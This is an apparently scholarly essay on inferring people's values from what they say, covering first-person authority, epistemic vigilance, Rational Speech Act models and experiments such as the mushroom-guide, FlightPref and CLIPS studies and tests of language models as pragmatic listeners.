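Even a sincere speaker can help a learner only if the speaker knows her own values. Most people assume she does. If Dana says she has a headache or would rather stay in tonight, asking for her evidence would normally be strange. Philosophers call this presumption first-person authority, and they disagree about what justifies it.

In his 1984 essay *First Person Authority*, Davidson traced the authority people have about their own beliefs to the difference between speaking and interpreting. Suppose Dana and her adviser both know that she holds the sentence "The bank is closed" to be true. Dana can normally assume she knows what she means by it, because nobody could interpret a speaker who generally didn't know what she meant. So she knows what she believes. Her adviser may be wrong about her belief because he may have misunderstood the sentence (perhaps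 she meant the river bank).

The explanation works well for beliefs, because to hold a sentence true is to believe what it says. It works less well for desires. If Dana holds "I want to save" true and knows what it means, she knows that she *believes* she wants to save, but it doesn't follow that she wants to. To extend the explanation to desires, Davidson would need some reason to think that she knows which outcomes she prefers as securely as she knows what she believes.

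Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) offers a better reason to take statements like Dana's seriously. Moran argues that we usually settle what our attitudes are by thinking about the things they concern. If Dana is asked whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the sky rather than searching her mind for a belief. If she is asked whether she wants to save, she may think about rent and old age and conclude that saving is worth it. By answering, she commits herself and partly makes up her mind. Moran contrasts this with a woman in therapy who accepts, on her therapist's word, that she feels betrayed by her brother, although she cannot see what he has done to deserve it. She knows about the feeling much as another person might, and can report it but not endorse it.

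On this view, Dana's adviser would miss the point if he answered "I want to save" with a chart of her spending, because she was telling him what she stands behind. But people do not always act on what they stand behind. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to quit, but finds at the tables that yesterday's resolution will not stop him unless he makes it again. Dana is in much the same position every payday. Her sincere statement largely settles what her values are if they are whatever she endorses on reflection, but not if they also include what moves her when she has $200 in her hand.

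Moran has also defended a view of testimony based on commitment. According to this assurance view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a person who tells you something gives you a kind of guarantee, which helps justify your belief without being evidence for it. Lackey objects that an eavesdropper who hears the same words and knows the same things about the speaker seems just as justified, although nobody has given the eavesdropper a guarantee. Her objection helps the case for learning values from recorded conversations, because the learner is always in the eavesdropper's position.

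Eric Schwitzgebel thinks people deserve much less authority than they get. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he argues that we make large mistakes even about our current experience, even when we are paying attention. For example, many people think they see most of the scene in front of them clearly, but if you look straight ahead and slowly bring in a playing card from the side, you can't identify it until it is surprisingly close to the center. Schwitzgebel also describes sincerely denying that he is angry about doing the dishes when his wife can see the anger on his face.

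A long-standing value should be harder to observe than a present feeling, since it shows only across many situations. In a 2010 paper on people who act contrary to their professed beliefs, Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but whose reactions to her students consistently suggest she believes otherwise. He regards a belief as a bundle of dispositions to speak, feel and act, and because Juliet has only some of them, he thinks it is not quite right to say either that she believes in equality or that she doesn't. He therefore does not conclude that she is lying or simply wrong about her belief. If wanting works the same way, Dana's "I want to save" may accurately describe how she plans and feels, but not how she spends.

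Schwitzgebel's evidence from vision supports doubts about values only by analogy, and someone who is wrong about the edges of her visual field may still know that she prefers tea to coffee. Experiments in which people invent reasons for their choices are more relevant. Moran could also reply that Schwitzgebel shows people making mistakes when they observe themselves, and that someone who makes up her mind is not observing anything. But this reply defends Dana's authority only over what she endorses, so a learner that also tries to infer what motivates her cannot rely on it.

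### Whether people really do trust by default

Reid thought trust comes naturally, and some psychologists have tried to show he was right. In one experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read supposed facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star," each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. The experimenters sometimes distracted them as they read that word. Gilbert predicted that if people automatically accept what they read and reject it only afterward, the distraction would make them remember false statements as true. The results confirmed this.

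Sperber and colleagues object that the participants had no reason to make the effort of rejecting the claim that a Monishna is a star, because nothing followed from its being false. They cite later experiments by Uri Hasson and colleagues, in which automatic acceptance disappeared when the statements were ones whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father." This undermines the claim that people believe whatever they hear until they have time to reconsider, though it doesn't show that they start out suspicious.

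Sperber and colleagues propose that people have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance," which guard against misinformation from others. A hearer wants the truth, but a speaker wants to affect the hearer, and a falsehood may do that just as well. They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us, but everyone is also watching everyone else, usually without noticing. Likewise, they argue, people could not trust one another in conversation unless they were also vigilant. Sperber (2013) argues in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, a reply to the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of this vigilance.

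Michaelian and others point to evidence that people are bad at detecting false testimony, which would make vigilance a poor explanation of why speakers are honest. The objection is weaker if hearers can discover a lie later. If Dana lies about her bank balance, a friend who can't tell from her face may still learn the truth when her card is declined. Dana knows this, which gives her a reason to be honest.

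If fear of exposure keeps people honest, they should be less honest about their values than about their bank balances, because lies about values are harder to detect. First-person authority adds to the problem, since the more readily hearers defer to a speaker about what she wants, the less closely they check and the less she risks by misleading them. They do not defer completely, and friends will notice if she praises thrift but never has any money. Some misreports also harm the speaker even if nobody detects them. A diner who asks for fish when she wants steak gets fish, so she has good reason to name the dish she wants. A learner therefore has better grounds for trusting requests that it is about to carry out than for trusting general descriptions of character, especially when the speaker cares what the listener thinks of her.

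## The case for treating speakers as cooperative and informative

A diner who wants steak has a reason to ask for it in a way the waiter will understand. If the menu lists two steaks, she will say which one she wants. If she just says "the steak," the waiter can guess from her phrasing that she noticed only one. Orders are neither true nor false, so a learner that relies only on truthful reports learns nothing from an order like "lock away my $200."

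Some researchers therefore assume instead that Dana chooses her words to inform or help her listener, and ask which values would have led her to choose them.

### How a listener reasons about a speaker

The usual tool is the three-layer rational speech act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes it as a direct formalization of Grice's account of conversation.

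The first is a literal listener, who hears an utterance u and rules out every state of the world in which u is false:

L₀(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) · P(w)

Here w is a possible state of the world and P(w) is its probability before anyone speaks. The term ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if u is true in w and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "proportional to," so the results must be scaled to add up to 1.

The second layer is a speaker who knows the true state and prefers words that would lead the literal listener to it:

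S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β · U(u, w)), where U(u, w) = ln L₀(w | u)

U is the speaker's utility, and β measures how reliably she picks the best words. Many versions also subtract a penalty for long or awkward phrases.

The third layer is a pragmatic listener, who works backward from the words to the state that probably prompted them:

L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the model with Alice, who says, "I ate some of the cookies." Bob takes her to mean some but not all, although "some" would also be literally true if she had eaten them all. Suppose there were three cookies, Bob thinks it equally likely that Alice ate none, one, two or three, and she could have said "none," "some" or "all." With β = 1, the probability that Alice chooses an utterance is proportional to the probability the literal listener would assign to the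 true state after hearing it.

| Cookies eaten | Literal listener, after "some" | Chance that Alice says "some" | Pragmatic listener, after "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/9 |

The inference comes from the last row. If Alice ate all three, the literal listener would be certain of it after hearing "all" but would give it a probability of one third after hearing "some." She is therefore three times as likely to say "all" as "some." When Bob hears "some," he weights the three remaining states by 1, 1 and 1/4, and the probability that she ate everything falls from 33 percent to 11 percent. With β = 2, it falls to 5 percent.

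Part of that drop comes from truthfulness alone. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, define a "uniformly truthful" speaker, who picks at random among the sentences she believes. After eating all three cookies, such a speaker would say "some" half the time, and Bob would put the chance that she ate everything at 20 percent. The rest of the drop depends on Alice's wanting to be informative. Scontras and colleagues make the same separation by rewriting the speaker's rule as a product:

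S₁(u | w) ∝ Truth(u, w) · Informativity(u)^β · Economy(u)^β

The three factors correspond to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. An utterance is more informative if it is true in fewer states. Setting β to zero removes the last two factors and leaves the uniformly truthful speaker.

### Three things a speaker might be trying to do

To learn values, the learner replaces states of the world with reward functions:

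L₁(R | u) ∝ S₁(u | R) · P(R)

To answer his question about cookies, Bob can compare how likely Dana would have been to say this if she valued saving with how likely she would have been to say it if she did not. Both likelihoods depend on what she was trying to achieve. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) compares three goals a speaker might have, using the example of a friend who is about to step into a busy street.

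- **Accurate beliefs.** The speaker wants the listener to know as much as possible, so U = ln L₀(R | u). Nothing in this goal makes an oncoming car more worth mentioning than a passing cloud.
- **A particular action.** The speaker decides which action a\* is best and tries to make the listener take it, so U = ln π(a\* | u, A). Here A is the set of available actions and π gives the probability that the listener takes each one after hearing u. This speaker might shout, "Cross after that car passes!"
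- **Good choices in general.** The speaker tries to give the listener beliefs that lead to high rewards, so U = Σ π(a | u, A) · R(a), summed over the available actions. This speaker might say, "Look both ways!", which also covers cars she cannot see and will still be good advice at the next crossing.

Sumers and colleagues call the third speaker "combined" because she influences actions through beliefs. But she gives no weight to accuracy for its own sake.

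Their later work uses a guide who helps tourists pick mushrooms. Each mushroom's reward is the sum of a value for its color (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and a value for its texture (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1). The guide knows these values and the tourists do not. Suppose a tourist must choose among a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a solid red one worth 0 and a striped blue one worth −3. If the guide truthfully says "Spots are +1," a tourist who takes her literally picks the spotted mushroom about 91 percent of the time at the noise level used in the simulations. If she exaggerates and says "Spots are +2," that rises to over 99 percent, so the false statement helps the tourist more than the true one.

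The 2021 simulations used colored shapes instead of mushrooms, and the speaker could send one message stating the value of one feature. The belief-based speaker always told the truth and earned the listener an average reward of 0.54. The action-based speaker told the truth only 33 percent of the time and earned 1.18, while the combined speaker told the truth 36 percent of the time and earned 1.28. But when the listener applied the same message to other sets of objects, the action-based speaker's messages earned 0.49 and the combined speaker's 0.52, both slightly less than truthful messages earned.

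Even a well-meaning speaker may say false things, so a learner that assumes only that speakers are helpful should not take Dana's "I desperately need to save" at face value. She may have added "desperately" because a mild remark would not have moved her adviser. A speaker can also be honest without helping the listener. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, point out that telling a tourist "Red is 0" can be true but useless.

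One remedy is to give the speaker a separate reason to be truthful. Liu and colleagues write her utility as

U = λ · U_helpfulness + (1 − λ) · U_honesty

where helpfulness is the combined speaker's expected reward, and honesty is 1 for a true utterance and −1 for a false one. At λ = 1 she cares only about being helpful, and at λ = 0 only about telling the truth. People seem to fall somewhere between, since Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, report that their participants traded the two goals off by degrees.

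### Instructions, descriptions and the horizon

Speakers also exaggerate less when they look further ahead. When the simulated speakers in the 2021 paper had to consider all nine objects, the combined speaker told the truth 53 percent of the time, up from 36 percent, and always did so in the limit of perfect rationality. The action-based speaker reached only 50 percent even in that limit, because it chose messages only to steer the listener to the best object, and a false message about that object's shape worked as well as a true one about its color.

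In 2022, Sumers and colleagues turned this into a model of how much independence a speaker expects the listener to have. The horizon H is the number of choices that the listener will make on the basis of one utterance. The speaker's utility is a weighted average:

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

The first term is the listener's expected reward from the current choice, and the second is the average reward over all the choices that might come later. A guide who accompanies a tourist to one patch of mushrooms has a horizon of 1. If the tourist will then visit three more patches alone, the horizon is 4.

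The guide can give an instruction, such as "Take the spotted red mushroom," or a description, such as "Blue is −2." A literal listener carries out an instruction if possible and otherwise chooses at random. The table shows the formula's results for the same three mushrooms, assuming every possible set of three is equally likely to come up later.

| Utterance | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
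| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Spots are +1" | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| "Spots are +2" (false) | 0.99 | **0.81** | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.73 | **0.84** | 0.91 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 | **1.08** |

The instruction to pick the spotted red mushroom is best for a single choice because it guarantees the right mushroom. It does badly later because two thirds of the possible patches contain no such mushroom, so the tourist has to guess. A description applies to every mushroom with the feature it mentions. "Green is +2" is useless in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, but it becomes the best thing to say once the tourist has enough patches ahead, because green matters most overall. Exaggerating the value of spots is still worthwhile over two patches, but over four the guide does better by telling the truth about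 blue.

Instructions become more useful relative to descriptions when there are more options, because an instruction can always identify the best mushroom, while a description of one feature may leave several candidates.

A learner can use this pattern in reverse. If it does not know how far ahead the speaker was looking, it can consider every possible horizon together with every possible reward function:

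L₁(R | u, A) ∝ Σ S₁(u | R, A, H) · P(H) · P(R), summed over H

If a speaker is assumed to be cooperative and informative, an instruction suggests that she has the near term in mind, and the learner should be cautious about applying it elsewhere. If Dana tells her assistant "Don't order that coat," she may object only to the coat. If she says "I'm trying to spend less on clothes," the assistant can better predict what she will want next month.

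### Why "the JetBlue flight" says more than the flight

Many real requests are part instruction and part description. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, study customers who ask an assistant to book flights. A customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" is picking one flight from a list, but she has also chosen to identify it by its airline and not by its price or departure time. Their speaker model therefore mixes two ways of producing an utterance:

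S₁(u | R, A) = α · p_action(u | R, A) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u | R)

The first part, p_action, describes a speaker who picks the flight she likes best and then uses words that would lead a listener to it:

p_action(u | R, A) = Σ p_refer(u | a, A) · p_opt(a | R, A), summed over the flights a

The second part, p_reward, describes a speaker who talks about her preferences regardless of the flights on the screen. The weight α measures her "nearsightedness," Lin and colleagues' term for how much she cares about getting the right flight now compared with helping the assistant choose well in future.

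Suppose the screen shows an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap American one, and the assistant considers three kinds of customer equally likely. All three prefer the JetBlue flight. "JetBlue" and "expensive" identify it equally well, so each customer has a one-half chance of using "JetBlue" merely to point it out. They differ in how likely they are to mention JetBlue when describing their preferences, for which the table uses made-up but reasonable numbers. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives:

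| Customer | Says "JetBlue" to pick the flight | Says "JetBlue" to describe her preferences | Mixture | Probability after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes JetBlue, indifferent to price | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 47% |
| Likes JetBlue, would rather pay less | 1/2 | 2/3 | 7/12 | 37% |
| Likes expensive flights, indifferent to airline | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 16% |

If she had silently clicked on the flight, the probability of each possible customer would have stayed at 33 percent. Her words raise the probability that she likes JetBlue from 67 percent to 84. They also make it slightly more likely that she prefers low fares, so the assistant should not conclude that she enjoys paying more. She may care more about the airline than the fare.

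The assistant's conclusion depends heavily on α. With α = 1, the words add no information beyond the click, and with α = 0, the assistant rules out the third customer completely. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a single remark is often ambiguous. Someone who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general, or she may have mentioned it only to distinguish the flight she wants from another cheap one.

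The nearsightedness weight plays much the same role as the horizon, but the two models combine present and future differently. In the horizon model, a single utterance can serve both. In the mushroom table, for example, "Blue is −2" is the best choice at H = 4 even though it is not the best for either the present or the future alone. Lin and colleagues average the words of two separate speakers, so their model gives no extra weight to such a compromise.

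### What the choice of words adds to a true report

Dana can truthfully say that she likes JetBlue and that she likes low fares without revealing which matters more to her. A learner that assumes she is trying to help can often infer which one does.

To infer which features matter most from what a speaker mentions, a listener must assume that the speaker wants to help it choose well, not just to inform it. In the mushroom example, a belief-based guide only wants to make the tourist's beliefs more accurate. If the tourist starts with no idea of any feature's value, learning the value of one feature removes as much uncertainty as learning another. The guide is then as likely to mention worthless red as valuable green, so her choice of topic carries no information. A guide who cares about the tourist's rewards will usually mention whatever affects them most. When this guide says "Green is +2,"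 the pragmatic listener in *How to talk so AI will learn* also infers that any texture is unlikely to be worth +2 or −2, even though she didn't mention texture.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) applies the same idea to people who compare two options and explain which they prefer. It assumes that the features they describe are the ones that matter to them. It then creates more training examples by changing the other features and keeping the preference the same.

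Requests can also reveal trade-offs. If the JetBlue flight costs $80 more and Dana asks for it anyway, a learner that assumes she wants the best available option can infer that flying JetBlue is worth at least $80 to her. If she later turns down JetBlue when the difference is $120, the learner can infer that it is worth at most $120. Few people could state such limits if asked, but inferring them again depends on Dana choosing well.

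A listener can learn from what a speaker leaves unsaid only if the speaker could have said it. Scontras and colleagues give the example of a person who sees pizza crumbs on John's plate and reports that he ate some of the pizza. If she has not seen the box, she cannot know whether he ate all of it, so a listener should not infer that he left any. Similarly, if Dana tells her adviser that she cares about easy access to her money and does not mention fees, he can infer that fees matter less to her only if she knows that her account charges them.

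### What the models take for granted

The most important assumption for learning values is that β is positive. *How to talk so AI will learn* requires β to be greater than zero, and *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) requires it to be at least zero. A negative β would describe a speaker who prefers whatever serves her stated goal worst. For the combined speaker, utility is an average of rewards, so reversing every reward reverses the utility:

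exp(−β · U(u, R)) = exp(β · U(u, −R))

A saboteur who values R therefore chooses the same words as a cooperative speaker who values −R, just like the mirror speaker. Scontras and colleagues advise modelers who need a negative β to suspect a mistake in how they set up the problem. That is sensible advice for linguists, who can usually check what a speaker was talking about, but a learner of values has to assume that β is positive.

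*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) assumes outright that the speaker has perfect knowledge and speaks only to be useful to the listener. Like the assumption of sincerity, this is more plausible for Dana's requests to an assistant than for her descriptions of her own character.

The basic models also assume that speaker and listener give words the same meanings. A literal listener needs to know what price counts as "cheap" for a flight before a pragmatic listener can reason about why Dana used the word. RSA models can relax this assumption by having the pragmatic listener infer the meaning too. Scontras and colleagues describe a version in which the weight that counts as "heavy" depends on whether the speaker is talking about an elephant or a backpack. But the more meanings the learner has to infer, the less it can conclude about values from the same words. If Dana asks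 for a "reasonable" hotel and is satisfied with an expensive one, she might like luxury or she might use "reasonable" loosely.

Finally, the learner needs to know what else the speaker could have said, and small changes to this list can change the conclusion. Suppose Alice could also have said "one" or "two," meaning exactly that number. She now has a more precise word than "some" however many cookies she ate, and with β = 1 she says "some" a quarter of the time in each case. Bob can no longer learn anything from her choice of "some," and the probability that she ate all three cookies returns to 33 percent. Removing "all" from the original list has the same effect.

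Scontras and colleagues call the choice of alternative utterances an open issue. Experimenters can avoid it by giving speakers a fixed list. In the mushroom study, participants chose from 9 instructions and 16 descriptions, and the learner assumed the same list. Lin and colleagues used short customer remarks from their training data as the alternatives. Ordinary conversation has no such list, so a learner may conclude that Dana does not care about something when it never occurred to her to mention it.

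Researchers can use language models instead of writing the list by hand. *Language and Experience* (2025) uses one to estimate how probable a piece of advice would be under each candidate theory of a task, including its rewards. The paper accepts that this is not an accurate model of human speakers, but argues that only the relative probabilities matter. However, the learner's conclusions depend on those relative probabilities, so any systematic error in them will affect what it infers about people's values. *PragReST* (2026) trains language models to make the comparison themselves by considering what a speaker would probably have said if she had meant something else.

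Other researchers doubt that listeners make such comparisons at all. Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, develop a probabilistic model based on relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's account of communication. In their main example, Peter offers Mary coffee, and she replies that she doesn't want energizing drinks at this time of day. Peter considers the interpretation that comes to mind most easily, that coffee is an energizing drink and she is declining it, and stops there because it answers his question. He does not first work out what a literal listener would conclude. Unger and Buschmeier argue that a literal listener makes sense only in very simple games where a few words refer to a few objects.

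Their account doesn't require a list of everything Mary might have said, but it does require an order in which interpretations come to mind, and in their model the experimenter supplies that order. For coffee, the order is fairly obvious because Peter has just mentioned it. But if Dana says that money isn't everything, her adviser might think first of her generosity or of her empty savings account, and his conclusion about her values will depend on which he thinks of first.

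## How well speaker models recover preferences in experiments

Researchers can test a speaker model by giving people values to communicate. The experimenter shows a participant a reward function, lets her talk, and then checks how much of the function a listener can infer from her words. A listener that reasons about why she chose those words should recover more than one that takes them literally. In the main experiments it usually did, although the advantage depended on the kind of statement the speaker made.

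### Recovering rewards from advice

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let people teach in their own words. They paired 208 people as teachers and learners. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect colored shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see each shape's value, and she sent the learner chat messages after each round. Both players' bonuses depended on the learner's score.

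Teachers commented on what the learner had just done in 63 percent of rounds and described the shapes in 34 percent. They said what the learner should have done instead in only 6 percent, so a system that understood only commands would have missed most of the teaching. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved.

To learn from these messages, the researchers wrote a program that gives each one a score for how positive it is and works out what it refers to. "I think Yellow is bad" scores −16 and refers to yellow shapes. "Top left would have been better" scores +17 and refers to the shapes in that corner. The program then looks for reward weights that explain the scores:

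sentiment = Σ (weight of a feature × number of times it occurs in what the message refers to) + noise

If the learner collects three pink squares and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent," the program raises its estimate of what pink squares are worth.

The researchers then ran the game again with programs in place of the human learners. A literal version learned from its teachers, and a neural network trained on the earlier conversations did about as well. A pragmatic version, which added Grice-inspired assumptions, came close to human performance, even though the human learners had the advantage of seeing their scores.

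Free conversation makes it hard to tell which assumption about the speaker is responsible for a result, so Sumers and colleagues used menus instead of free text in their 2022 mushroom experiment. They recruited 119 people and kept the 99 who passed their checks. Each participant advised 28 tourists by choosing an instruction or a description from the menus, which produced 2,772 messages. Participants were asked to choose the most helpful message and knew whether each tourist would then visit zero, one or three more patches alone. They never saw what the tourists picked, so they had to rely on their own sense of what would help. As the speaker model predicts, they favored instructions for tourists who would visit no more patches and descriptions for the others.

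Sumers and colleagues gave these messages to five simulated listeners. The first column shows the average reward each listener would earn per mushroom across all possible patches after a single message. Choosing at random earns 0, and knowing every value earns 1.75. The second column shows regret when the listeners also learned by trial and error. Regret is the total reward they lost over 25 picks compared with always choosing the best mushroom.

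| Listener | Average future reward | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes the speaker is thinking of one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes the speaker is thinking of four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows how many patches the tourist will visit | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers how far ahead the speaker is looking | 0.94 | 9.55 |

All the pragmatic listeners beat the literal one. Inferring the speaker's horizon worked about as well as knowing it, which is encouraging because a real assistant would rarely know it. The listener that inferred the horizon earned slightly more future reward than the one that knew it, apparently because participants did not follow the theory exactly. But a listener can recover only part of a speaker's preferences from one message, and even the best listener earned little more than half of what it would have earned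 with full knowledge.

Sumers and colleagues set β, the speaker's reliability, by trying ten values on the same messages they used to compare the listeners. This may make the pragmatic listeners look slightly better than they are, but the pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon outperformed the literal listener at all ten values.

### Why believing descriptions worked better

The advantage came entirely from instructions. The listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.42 more per mushroom than the literal listener on the 1,203 instructions, but 0.07 less on the 1,569 descriptions.

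A literal tourist who is told to take the spotted red mushroom learns nothing about patches without one, while a pragmatic tourist can infer that spots are probably good and look for them in other patches. Literal listeners can also keep following an instruction after it stops being useful. In the 25-pick test, one whose guide had told it to take solid green mushrooms kept taking them whenever they appeared, even after experience suggested that spotted green ones were better.

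When giving descriptions, participants almost always told the truth, even when a false statement would have earned the tourist more. The speaker model wrongly assumes that guides care only about the tourist's rewards and will exaggerate when that helps. So when a guide says "Spots are +1," the pragmatic listener infers that the true value could well be +2, while the literal listener correctly takes the statement as true.

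For descriptions, assuming that speakers are truthful worked better than assuming only that they want to help. Assuming truthfulness doesn't help with instructions, so the learner has to reason about what the speaker was trying to achieve. By my arithmetic, a listener that reasoned about instructions and simply believed descriptions would have averaged about 0.98. Sumers and colleagues suggest building truthfulness into the speaker's goals, as Liu and colleagues later did.

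The design may have encouraged some of this truthfulness. In eight extra trials, participants had to state the value of a feature the experimenters had chosen, and the experimenters excluded anyone who gave the true value fewer than seven times. These trials could not detect exaggeration, because the options ran only from −1 to +1, but they may have led participants to think that the true value was the right answer.

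### Combining words with choices

Every mushroom message on the menus was either an instruction or a description, but real requests often mix the two. To study such requests, Lin and colleagues created a game called FlightPref in 2022. One player, the customer, received eight numbers that specified how much to like or dislike features such as the airline, the price and the number of stops. The other player, the assistant, saw three flights at a time and had to book the customer's favorite. The customer opened with a request, and in each round the assistant could either guess or ask for another request. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong guess lost 100 and asking lost 20. Players received 20 cents for every 25 points.

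The players produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Some were as short as "jetblue one," while in others the player tried to cover every preference at once. Lin and colleagues then tested whether their model could use these utterances to predict the customer's favorite flight in 1,000 new sets of three, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The full model, which treats a request as partly a choice of flight and partly a description of tastes, was right 59.1 percent of the time. That was a relative gain of 12 percent over a model that used the request only to identify a flight, which was right 52.8 percent of the time. But a model that treated requests only as descriptions of tastes reached 57.8 percent, so most of the gain came from using those descriptions. Also accounting for the customer's choice of flight added only 1.3 percentage points. A learner given the exact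 values of three of the eight numbers, and no information about the others, would score 60.2 percent.

Modeling the speaker made a larger difference. When Lin and colleagues had the program predict tastes directly from the words, without calculating how likely each kind of customer was to say them, accuracy fell to about 53 percent.

Customers' requests were most useful early in a game. Customers kept mentioning the features they felt most strongly about, so later requests repeated much of what the model had already learned, but each new choice of flight provided some evidence about every feature. An assistant that serves the same person for months may learn her strongest preferences from her first few remarks and her finer trade-offs from what she picks.

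These results come from favorable conditions, because Lin and colleagues tested their models on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had communicated best. The model also made basic comprehension mistakes. Its component for matching requests to flights was correct only 74 percent of the time, and ignoring the requests it misread improved the inferred preferences.

A request can also be ambiguous until the listener looks at what the speaker is doing. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system called CLIPS that uses both kinds of evidence. It works as follows:

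1. For each goal the person might have, CLIPS computes a plan in which she and the assistant pursue it together.
2. It lists short commands that would summarize part of that plan, such as "hand over the blue key."
3. A language model, given a few examples of commands and matching sentences, estimates how likely the person's actual sentence would be as a way of expressing each command.
4. CLIPS raises the probability of goals whose plans make both her words and her actions likely.

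If π is the plan for goal g, c is a command and u is what she said, the last two steps are

P(u | π) = Σ P(u | c) · P(c | π), summed over c

P(g | actions, u) ∝ P(g) · P(actions | π) · P(u | π)

In CLIPS, the language model only estimates how people phrase things, and the rest of the system infers what the person wants. CLIPS doesn't count the assistant's own actions as evidence of the person's goal, because an assistant that had not yet moved might otherwise conclude that her goal requires no help.

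Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a player needs keys to reach one of four gems, and on 25 household tasks. In one household task, a person sets out three plates and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to infer that she wants three of each. The table shows the probability that each method assigned to the true goal, and how often the help it chose was correct.

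| Method | True goal, gems | Correct help, gems | True goal, household | Correct help, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% | 63% | 87% |
| Same model, words only | 55% | 90% | 37% | 59% |
| Same model, actions only | 31% | 43% | 25% | 61% |
| Literal instruction following | – | 58–65% | – | 64% |
| GPT-4V | 29% | 39% | – | – |
| Human observers | 67% | 83% | – | – |

On the gem puzzles, inference from actions alone did barely better than guessing among the four gems. The words-only model and the literal assistant received the same sentence, so comparing them shows what the speaker model contributes. In one puzzle, the player asks for one red key but needs two to reach her gem. The literal assistant fetches one, while CLIPS infers what plan would lead someone to say this and fetches both. On the household tasks, the words-only model's help was correct slightly less often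 than the literal assistant's, but the model left out far less of what the person needed.

The result for GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, is mainly of historical interest. GPT-4V received only the last frame of each puzzle, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspect that it struggled with the spatial planning. CLIPS had an easier task than a real assistant would, because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves and the 100 human participants only watched and judged. The experiment shows that CLIPS can interpret instructions from the kind of speaker its designers had in mind.

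### Current language models as listeners

Recent systems leave more of this work to language models, and some simply ask people what they prefer. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), one system is a language model instructed to ask one question at a time, offer answers such as a scale from 1 to 5, and write a profile of the user's preferences from the replies. This applies the truthful-report assumption to modest questions, such as how much detail someone wants in an explanation. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains a model to ask better clarifying questions, but it uses conversations that GPT-4 generated and acknowledges that real people's preferences could differ from the simulated ones.

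Other systems infer preferences from ordinary conversation. *Where and What* (2026) considers a shopper discussing items in a scene. For each item, it compares how well two hypotheses, that she likes it and that she doesn't, explain what she has said. The paper makes this comparison explicitly because language models often do poorly at separating a person's preferences from the surface of the conversation.

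Evidence on how well language models infer what speakers mean is mixed. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a party game in which one player sees a number between 0 and 100 on a scale such as hot to cold and gives a clue, and another player guesses the number. For 70 on that scale, one person's clue was "early winter." Using data from 708 people, the study found that the best models guessed about as accurately as humans. Adding an explicit RSA calculation did not significantly improve the models' guesses, possibly because they already reason this way. Their written reasoning often compares the clue with others the speaker could have given.

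However, the models' guesses were too confident. They tended to put most of their probability on a few numbers, while people's guesses varied widely. If Dana asked for a "reasonable" hotel, an overconfident learner might settle on $140 a night when she could have meant anything from $90 to $200. Overconfidence may also explain why RSA did not help, because it left little uncertainty for the calculation to redistribute.

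Models were worse at giving clues. People guessing from clues by Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, missed the number by about 15 points on average. Adding an RSA step, in which the model considered how a listener would interpret 32 possible clues, reduced the error to about 12. With clues from people, the error was 9.

*PragReST* found that training models to compare alternative wordings improved their grasp of implied meaning. After this training, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 came within one percentage point of human accuracy on three tests. On the hardest of these, which asks what a speaker is referring to indirectly, its accuracy rose from 72 to 80 percent, compared with 76 percent after similar training without the comparisons. On one of the other tests, errors from reading too literally fell by half, but errors from inferring more than the context supports did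 not. Inferring too much may be more harmful when learning values, because the learner would attribute preferences to Dana that she never implied.

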